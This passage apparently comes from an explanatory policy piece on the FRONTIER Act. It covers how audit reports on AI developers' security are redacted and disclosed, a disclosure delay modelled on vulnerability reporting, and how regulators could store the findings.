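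The FRONTIER Act instead gives that task to the developer, which would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. It would also have to explain what kind of information it removed and why. Officials could challenge excessive redactions in the six-monthly assessments, and the Under Secretary would rule on them within 30 days. The bill contains no such procedure for the yearly audits.

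More detail could be published once the auditor has re-tested a repair. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, giving the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and the published detail lets other developers look for the same fault. Some findings, such as a building's layout or how staff detect intruders, should stay private even after repair because a thief could still use them.

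A regulator needs the full findings to enforce anything, but storing them would create a target for attackers, just as a central database of asset inventories would. Officials could read most reports at the developer's premises and keep only the summary and the repair dates. The bill would instead have assessors send their full reports to the Under Secretary, and the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Under Secretary would also report security and safety incidents to Congress each year with the companies' names removed, though there are so few developers that readers could often guess which company each incident involved.
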